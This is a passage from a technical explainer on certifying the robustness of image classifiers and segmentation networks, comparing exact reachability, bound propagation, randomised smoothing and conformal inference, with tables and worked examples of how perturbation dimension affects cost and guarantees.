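To find the minimum, the verifier takes the lower end of $\theta_i$'s range when $a_i$ is positive and the upper end when $a_i$ is negative. This last step takes about $r$ multiplications, far fewer than the pass through the network, so one pass takes almost as long for a single parameter as for a thousand. But more parameters, or wider ranges, usually make more units unstable and loosen the bound.

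Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) provide data on the effect of width in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They let each colour channel of one sensitive pixel in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to $\varepsilon$, which gives $r = 3$. On 100 images, they compared their exact method, limited to an hour per image, with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation tool, and with a zonotope tool.

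| $\varepsilon$ | Exact: robust | Exact: not robust | Exact: timed out | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 75 | 76 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 13 | 83 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 87 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

DeepPoly took about 76,000 seconds in total at every value of $\varepsilon$, so the wider ranges didn't slow it down, but they did make its answers less useful. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 35 images were robust, but DeepPoly could prove this for only five. The network also failed on most images at that width, so better bounds would not have certified many more.

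Tran and colleagues' timings appear to contradict this. On the medium digit network, their version of DeepPoly took from 214 to 3,148 seconds as the pixels and ranges increased, and on the large one it ran out of memory in four of the nine settings. They had reimplemented DeepPoly inside their own tool, as they had with the zonotope method, so the slowdown may come from how their code stored the sets. The nearly constant times that Yang and colleagues measured agree better with how DeepPoly works.

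### Exact search

An exact, or complete, verifier splits on unstable units until the network is linear on each piece. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe its cost as exponential in the number of unstable units. This is a worst case, which a low-dimensional perturbation set can rule out for a single layer.

Suppose the image depends linearly on the parameters and the layer has $N$ unstable units. Each unit switches on or off along one flat boundary in the parameter space. With one parameter, the boundaries are points on a line, and $N$ points divide a line into at most $N + 1$ pieces. In general, the number of pieces is at most

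$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{N}{i},$$

with the terms beyond $i = N$ equal to zero. For 30 unstable units, the limits are:

| $r$ | Greatest number of linear pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 466 |
| 3 | 4,526 |
| 6 | 768,212 |
| 30 or more | 1,073,741,824 |

Most combinations of active and inactive units therefore can't occur on a low-dimensional set. A verifier benefits from this only if it tracks how the pixels depend on the parameters and discards impossible combinations early. If it starts from the box enclosing the set, many of the impossible combinations become possible again.

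The exact method of Yang and colleagues benefits from low dimension in another way, because it represents each set by its corners and faces. It tests whether a ReLU boundary cuts the set by checking whether there are corners on both sides, which requires no linear programming. But an $r$-dimensional box has $2^r$ corners. One colour pixel gives 8, and a greyscale 5 by 5 patch gives more than 33 million, so the approach suits only sets with few parameters.

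Even with three parameters, the number of output sets can be large. For one CIFAR-10 image, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.10 increased the number of sets from 42,931 to 2,722,864 and the time from 49 seconds to 49 minutes. Each channel's range became five times as wide, which multiplied the volume of the perturbation set by $5^3 = 125$ and the number of output sets by about 63. If boundaries are spread fairly evenly through the parameter space, a larger volume contains more pieces, so widening every range has a greater effect when $r$ is high.

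Yang and colleagues also offer a faster version that splits fully only on the units with the most influence on the output. For every other unit, it keeps only one side of the split. With 1% of the units selected and $\varepsilon = 0.10$, it finished in 5.2 seconds with 143 sets. The network can produce every output this version finds, so it can expose a failure, but it can't prove robustness because a failure might be in a part it dropped. Relaxed reachability does the reverse, keeping every possible output and adding some impossible ones.

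Joining sets can also save time, provided it doesn't make many more units unstable. BaVerLy, a tool by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, verifies the L-infinity balls around several images together. It analyses each ball separately through the early layers, then joins the balls for which the network performs similar computations. If the joint proof fails, it removes one suspect ball and continues with the others. BaVerLy made complete verification 2.3 times as fast on average. Choosing how finely to split a brightness or rotation range involves the same trade-off.

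### Memory failures on segmentation networks

In 2025, Hashemi and colleagues tried two deterministic tools, α,β-CROWN and NNV (which contains the ImageStar method), on three segmentation networks for chest X-rays, retinal scans and road scenes. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory. The researchers attribute this to the size of the models and the high perturbation levels.

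The number of weights can't fully explain the failures. The three networks have between 5.5 and 14.8 million parameters, but Tran and colleagues verified VGG16, which has 138 million, in about a minute on extremely small sets. The size of the output may matter more. To certify every label in a road scene of 720 by 960 pixels with 12 classes, a verifier must bound 7.6 million margins, compared with nine for a digit. Hashemi and colleagues don't report how the tools performed on the same networks with fewer perturbation parameters or narrower ranges, so it's unclear whether dimension was the obstacle or whether either tool could handle a one-parameter shadow on these images.

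The evidence about dimension comes from a different use of NNV. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues trained a small ReLU surrogate to imitate the large network. They used NNV to compute the surrogate's reachable set and a statistical step to allow for the difference between the two networks. The surrogate's inputs are the perturbation's $r$ coefficients.

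Hashemi and colleagues later tried the surrogate method on the same segmentation networks and datasets with higher-dimensional perturbations, and it failed. They report that training became infeasible and that NNV ran out of time or memory on the surrogate because of the dimension of its input set. The large segmentation network can't have caused the memory errors, since NNV analysed only the small surrogate.

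By a rough calculation, the input set alone could take 372 of the machine's 512 gigabytes of memory. The largest darkening set has $r = 124{,}416$, so a star for it needs 124,416 generators, each with 124,416 entries, whereas a single shadow over the same pixels needs one generator. At eight bytes per entry, the darkening set's generators take 124 gigabytes before the first layer. Storing a lower and an upper limit for every coefficient as ordinary linear constraints takes another 248 gigabytes. Most of these numbers are zeros, so a more compact format would help at the start, but the first fully connected layer would fill in the zeros.

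The VGGNet16 benchmark in the 2026 verification competition comes closer to a controlled test of dimension, because it varies how many pixels can change while using a single network.

### Hard proofs with a single parameter

A one-parameter set can still be hard to verify if many units switch within its range. Tran and colleagues tested such a set on the VGG networks. Each image in the set lay some fraction of the way from a photograph of a bell pepper to an attacked version of it, and that fraction could vary by only $10^{-7}$ or $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

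| Network and position along the path | Exact method, width $10^{-7}$ | Exact method, width $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 50% | 65 s | 64 s |
| VGG19, 50% | 234 s | 1,770 s |
| VGG19, 80% | 67 s | 175 s |
| VGG19, 97% | 77 s | 122 s |

Doubling the width at the halfway point made the exact proof take more than seven times as long on VGG19 but made no difference on VGG16. The dimension and the widths were the same for both networks, so the contrast must come from how each network behaves near those images.

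These sets are also far too narrow to describe a physical change. Even if the attack had changed a pixel from black to white, that pixel could vary by only 0.00005 of a grey level within the wider set. Covering the whole path in pieces of that width would take five million proofs, or almost ten years if each proof took a minute. Wider pieces may well have been possible on parts of the path, but Tran and colleagues don't report any for these networks.

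The exact method did better near the attacked image. From 98% of the way there, it found images that VGG19 labelled as a strawberry, while the approximate method could only return "unknown".

A curved set can make the same unit switch several times. In the earlier example of a rotated white line, one pixel goes from black to white and back as the angle increases. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.5)$ from that pixel's value $v$ switches on at about 2.9 degrees and off again at 8.6 degrees. A brightness offset without clipping moves the image along a straight line in pixel space, so it can switch a first-layer unit only once.

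Deeper layers can create repeated switching even when the set is straight. Consider a network that applies this function ten times in a row to a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

$$t(y) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 0.5).$$

The function $t$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second application gives two peaks, a third gives four, and after ten the output has 512 peaks made up of 1,024 straight pieces. Each application contains one unstable unit, so ten unstable units produce all $2^{10}$ possible cases with a single parameter. The limit of $N + 1$ pieces therefore applies to one layer but not to deep networks. Trained networks probably don't fold their inputs so efficiently, but the ReLU structure allows it.

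With one parameter, this network is still easy to verify by brute force. If the verifier divides $\theta$ into 1,024 equal cells, every unit is stable in every cell, and each proof is a simple linear calculation. If six parameters each needed 1,024 divisions, a uniform grid would have about $10^{18}$ cells.

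## How dimension affects guarantees based on sampling

A grid over the parameters needs more cells with every added dimension, but the accuracy of an estimate from a given number of random images doesn't depend on the perturbation dimension $r$. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small city. Sampling also needs only a network's outputs, so it works on architectures that deterministic verifiers can't handle. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2021) used sampling to certify large networks on which existing verifiers gave no conclusive result. Their tool keeps testing until it has enough evidence to prove a statement about probabilities.

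A high dimension still limits guarantees based on sampling. In randomised smoothing, it shrinks the range of changes that a certificate covers, and in conformal inference, it affects which images the sample is likely to contain.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that decides by vote. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common label:

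$$g(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_c \Pr[f(x+\delta) = c], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here every pixel receives its own normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard certificate in 2019. If the top label has a share $p_A$ of the vote and the runner-up has $p_B$, then $g$ keeps its answer for every image within an L2 distance of

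$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With shares of 99% and 1%, $R$ is $2.33\sigma$.

The formula works because moving the image moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. A move of length $d$ can lower the top label's share from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ at worst. If the share starts at 99%, it stays at or above 91% after a move of length $\sigma$ and can fall to 50% only after a move of at least $2.33\sigma$. The certificate therefore covers every image in the ball, including those an attacker would choose.

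The true shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from a sample, with a stated confidence. If all $N$ noisy copies receive the same label, $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/N}$ with 99.9% confidence. This limits $R$ to $2.46\sigma$ for 1,000 copies and $3.81\sigma$ for 100,000. The method typically uses tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per image, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

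The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, so a system that runs the base classifier $f$ alone gets no guarantee. $g$ also tends to be inaccurate if $f$ was trained only on clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the usual remedy is to train $f$ on noisy images.

Neither the formula nor the number of copies depends on the number of pixels. But even a small physical change can move an image outside an L2 ball if it affects every pixel, because brightening $n$ intensities by $b$ moves the image a distance of $b\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and shares of 99% and 1%, $R$ is 0.23. For a digit with 784 pixels, this radius covers a brightness shift of 0.008, or about two grey levels. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, it covers a shift of 0.0006, or about a sixth of a grey level.

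### Noise on the transformation parameters

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by adding the noise to the parameters of a physical change. For brightness, each copy gets a single random offset, added to all its pixels. If the offset has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the shares are again 99% and 1%, the certificate covers brightness shifts of up to 0.23 at any image resolution.

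The argument requires the change to be what Li and colleagues call resolvable, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with another parameter value. Brightness offsets qualify because a shift of 0.1 followed by a random shift of 0.05 equals a single shift of 0.15, though clipping between the two steps would break this rule. Gaussian blur also qualifies because the variances of successive blurs add up. Blur can't be negative, and Li and colleagues found that an exponential distribution gives better certificates for it than a normal distribution.

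Rotation isn't resolvable, because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so two small turns don't give exactly the same image as one larger turn. TSS therefore adds noise to the pixels instead. It certifies the smoothed classifier at many sampled angles and uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how far any image in between can be from the nearest sampled one. If every in-between image is within the certified L2 radius of a sampled one, the certificates cover the whole range of angles.

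On ImageNet, TSS certified 30.4% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Super-DeepG certified 18% of smaller photographs for rotations of up to 5 degrees. These results don't show which method is better, because the networks and their training differed, and Super-DeepG certifies the original network rather than a smoothed version of it.

With more parameters, smoothing needs more noise. If $r$ coefficients can each change by up to $b$, the farthest corner of the set lies $b\sqrt{r}$ from its centre. With shares of 99% and 1%, covering that corner requires

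$$\sigma = \frac{b\sqrt{r}}{2.33}.$$

For one parameter, the noise level $\sigma$ is $0.43b$. For 18,576 separately darkened intensities, it is $59b$, so the noise would be far larger than the changes the guarantee is meant to cover.

Some newer work uses more realistic variation than simple noise. The method in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) combines a classifier's predictions on synthesised views of a radar target. It improved accuracy on unaltered images and under every attack tested, but resisting those attacks doesn't prove robustness.

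Another way to make the noise realistic is to discard noisy copies that look implausible and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, found that this can invalidate the usual certificate. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten, and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes. That label accounts for only 9% of all copies, and the other labels together account for 1%. Putting 90% and 10% into the formula gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$, but the correct inputs, 9% and 1%, give $0.49\sigma$. The share of discarded copies can also change as the image moves, which the usual proof doesn't allow for.

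In one example from Khilji and colleagues, a filter keeps a copy only when the classifier is more than 90% sure of its label. Using vote shares among the remaining copies gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. The usual formula stays valid if the filter keeps a convex set, such as all brightness offsets between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. For other sets, Khilji and colleagues recommend calculating vote shares out of all the copies, including the discarded ones.

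### How ranked errors give a guarantee

Conformal inference does not change the network. It draws images at random from the perturbation set, computes an error score for each, and ranks the scores. The rank of a score gives an upper bound on how often a new random image will score higher.

Hashemi and colleagues used $m = 8{,}000$ images to calibrate the limit and took the score at rank $\ell = 7{,}999$, the second largest. Let $q$ be the score that exactly 99.9% of random images stay below. The chosen limit is lower than $q$ only if at most one of the 8,000 calibration scores exceeds $q$. Each score does so with probability 0.001, so one expects eight. The chance of finding none or one is

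$$0.999^{8000} + 8000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{7999} \approx 0.0003 + 0.0027 = 0.0030.$$

The limit therefore holds for at least 99.9% of new random images, with a confidence of about 99.7%. This is a probabilistic guarantee with two separate numbers:

- **Coverage** (0.999) is the share of images, drawn from the same distribution, whose scores stay within the limit.
- **Confidence** (0.997) is the chance that the calibration sample produces a limit with at least that coverage.

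The calculation is the same for every network and every $r$. It requires independent calibration images from the same distribution as the new image and a score formula fixed before calibration.

Higher coverage takes more samples. With the same rule and confidence, coverage of 0.999999 would require about eight million calibration images. The confidence also applies to each analysis separately. Over 200 independent analyses, there is a 45% chance that at least one has coverage below 0.999.

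### From random images to output bounds

For a segmentation network, the method must bound a score for every class at every output pixel. On CamVid, a collection of road scenes, this amounts to 8,294,400 outputs per image. Hashemi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. **Sampling.** They draw coefficient vectors from the allowed ranges, build the altered images and run the original network on them. About 4,000 training images determine the shape of the output set, and 8,000 others are kept for calibration.
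2. **Reduction.** They look for the direction in which the training outputs vary most, remove that component from the data and repeat. This is principal component analysis, and it describes each output by a short list of coordinates.
3. **Projection.** They take the convex hull of the training outputs in these coordinates. A "clipping block" moves any new output that falls outside the hull to the nearest point in it.
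4. **Calibration.** They convert the clipped coordinates back into full outputs and subtract these from the network's true outputs. Each difference is divided by a typical size taken from the training images, and the largest result is the image's error score.
5. **Inflation.** The second-largest calibration score sets the width of a box of possible errors. Adding this box to the hull gives the final set of outputs.

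For example, suppose a network has a single output, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.1 on the training images. The clipping block leaves a new output of 0.8 unchanged and moves 0.42 to 0.5, an error of 0.08. If calibration gives an error limit of 0.1, the final range is 0.4 to 1.2. The method doesn't assume that the training images reached the true extremes, because the calibration errors measure how far the outputs for other random images fall outside the training range.

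The error score is a maximum over all outputs, so the coverage applies to the whole picture at once. Separate guarantees for each pixel would be much weaker. If each of the 691,200 pixels had an error probability of 0.001, adding these up would give an upper bound of 691 on the probability of an error anywhere in the picture, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Finally, the method computes a range for each class score at each pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Using separate ranges discards the dependencies between scores, much as an enclosing box discards those between pixels, so the method may mark some pixels as "unknown" even though their labels never change.

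The clipping block replaces the small surrogate network in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, so the new method does not have to represent the input set. It uses the coefficients only to generate random images. Processing each image then takes the same amount of computation, whether it was generated from one coefficient or 100,000.

### The darkening experiments

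Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on 200 images across three datasets, using the darkening sets described earlier with $e = 5/255$. The table gives the smaller and larger pixel selections in their illustrated examples, about 1% and 6% of each image. The run times are per-image averages over all experiments on each network, including some that perturbed the whole image within an L-p ball.

| Dataset | Darkened pixels | $r$ | Average run time |
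|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 2,621 and 15,726 | 2,621 and 15,726 | 5.6 minutes |
| OCTA-500 retinal scans | 924 and 5,544 | 924 and 5,544 | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid road scenes | 6,192 and 41,472 | 18,576 and 124,416 | 18.3 minutes |

One per cent of a CamVid image is 6,912 pixels, so the figure of 6,192 may have two digits swapped. This makes little difference to the argument.

Run time depended mainly on the network and the number of samples, and only slightly on the size and dimension of the perturbation. Deterministic tools had run out of memory on the same three networks. The analysis is still far too slow to check video frames as they arrive, because each frame needs its own sample.

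The main result for each setting is the robustness value, the percentage of output pixels that the method marks as robust. Hashemi and colleagues plot its average against $r$ for each dataset but don't list the values in a table. With a coverage of 0.999, at least 99.9% of random images from the darkening set keep the original label at every pixel marked robust.

A test of how loose the bounds were used one CamVid image with the largest darkening set and ran the network on a million new random images. The observed output ranges totaled 53% of the width of the computed ranges, so the computed ranges were nearly twice as wide as necessary for those images. This is a modest excess for 8.3 million outputs, but the bounds may be looser or tighter for other CamVid images.

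The reported share of outputs outside the bounds was 3.08 in a million, far below the permitted one in a thousand. Counting failing images out of a million would give a whole number of millionths, so this figure may be a share of individual output values instead. Either way, the check used random images rather than an attack, so it tested the bounds on typical members of the set.

### What random draws leave out

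Typical members of a high-dimensional set are very much alike. Suppose the coefficients of the smaller CamVid set are independent and uniform, each on an interval of width $e$. One coefficient has a standard deviation of $e/\sqrt{12}$, and the mean of all $r$ has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{12r}} = \frac{e}{\sqrt{12 \times 18{,}576}} \approx \frac{e}{472}.$$

Some pixels in each random image are near the dark end of their range and others near the light end, but the average stays close to the middle. There is roughly a one in 200 chance that at least one of 8,000 calibration images has an average more than about 1% of the range from the middle.

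This matters when many pixels change an output in the same direction. If a linear output has weights of equal size on all $r$ coefficients, the worst case sets each coefficient to whichever end of its range lowers the output. This changes the output by $\sqrt{3r}$ times its standard deviation over random images. The table shows how quickly such coordinated changes become rare in random samples as $r$ grows.

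| $r$ | Worst change, in standard deviations | Chance that all coefficients fall in the darkest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | $10^{-1}$ |
| 10 | 5.5 | $10^{-10}$ |
| 100 | 17 | $10^{-100}$ |
| 18,576 | 236 | $10^{-18576}$ |
| 124,416 | 611 | $10^{-124416}$ |

For example, suppose the network changes a pixel's label from road to pavement when the average coefficient is more than nine tenths of the way to the dark end. With 18,576 independent coefficients, the chance that a random image causes this is below $10^{-2500}$. The method could correctly report a coverage of 0.999, or even 0.999999, although making every selected pixel fully dark would change the label, and running the network once on that image would show this.

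With one shared parameter, the same failure would occupy a tenth of the range. The chance that 8,000 uniform samples all miss it is $0.9^{8000}$, or about $10^{-366}$. For a brightness shift between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the largest gap between neighbouring samples would typically be about 0.00024, a sixteenth of a grey level. A coverage of 0.999 would mean that the shifts that violate the bounds have a total length of at most 0.0002. The samples still wouldn't prove that no failure exists, because one could fit between them, but a Lipschitz bound on the network's outputs could rule that out.

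In a high-dimensional set, the remaining 0.1% is harder to interpret. It can contain every image in which the pixels darken together, as they do under a shadow or a change of exposure. The method's run time is nearly constant, but it solves an easier problem than the one deterministic tools couldn't solve, since its guarantee is about random images from the set instead of all of them.

This easier question is the right one for electronic noise, which varies almost independently between sensor elements. A guarantee for noise drawn from a measured distribution is more informative about a noisy camera than a failed proof on an L-infinity ball. The scattered darkening in these experiments follows a much less realistic distribution.

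### Choosing the distribution

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a prior distribution on the perturbations. They say the method gives useful assurance where deterministic tools can't finish, and they propose robust conformal inference as future work.

Robust conformal inference raises the error limit so that the guarantee still holds when the real distribution differs from the sampling distribution by a stated amount. How much this would help depends on the measure of difference. A common one is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is 0.01, coverage can fall by at most 0.01. But an attacker who always chooses the darkest image produces a distribution at distance 1 from any continuous one, so the limit would guarantee nothing. The method would therefore be better suited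 to small errors in measured noise than to an adversary.

A user can already include coordinated changes by deliberately sampling them. For instance, one in ten sampled images could use a single random strength for all its darkened pixels, while the other nine use independent values. Total coverage of 0.999 would then guarantee coverage of at least 0.99 among the images with a shared strength, because even if all the misses were in that group, they would make up only 1% of it. This would require no extra samples, but the output bounds would probably be wider.

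### Comparing the two guarantees

Smoothing is difficult to apply to segmentation because it must run a statistical test for every output pixel. Fischer, Baader and Vechev, in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, corrected for the number of tests and let the method abstain on uncertain pixels. Later refinements can be slow. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, cite one that took 1,204 seconds and 153,600 samples per image. They instead trained networks with a built-in limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes, which gives L2 certificates for street scenes in less than a tenth of a second without sampling.

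Hashemi and colleagues compared their method with smoothing on Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. For a network with 65.9 million parameters, they used a simpler version of their method that omits the clipping block. They used 921 calibration images for a coverage of 0.99. Their table gives the confidence as 0.997, though the formula above yields 0.999. The analysis took 3.5 minutes on average. They conclude that their method is much less conservative than smoothing, but acknowledge that the two kinds of guarantee are formulated differently.

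| | Randomised smoothing | Conformal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Network it describes | the smoothed network | the original network |
| Images it covers | every image within the radius | a stated share of images from a chosen distribution |
| What the confidence refers to | the estimated vote shares | the calibration sample |
| Effect of a larger $r$ | each parameter can vary less for the same noise | coordinated changes become rarer in the sample |

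A network will usually keep more labels unchanged on 99% of random images than on every image in the same set, so a higher robustness value can come entirely from the weaker requirement. The gap is especially large for high-dimensional inputs such as Cityscapes images, which have 6.3 million input values each. A random image from an L2 ball of radius $R$ typically moves only about $R/2{,}500$ in any one chosen direction, including the most damaging one, while an attacker can move the full distance $R$ in that direction.

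It also matters that the two methods were tested on different networks, since smoothing can change both a network's accuracy and its robustness. A fairer test would apply conformal inference to the smoothed network, on the same ball, and then attack the pixels that only conformal inference marks as robust. If the attack changed few of those labels, smoothing's lower score would mostly reflect loose bounds, but if it changed many, conformal inference's higher score would come from leaving out the worst images.
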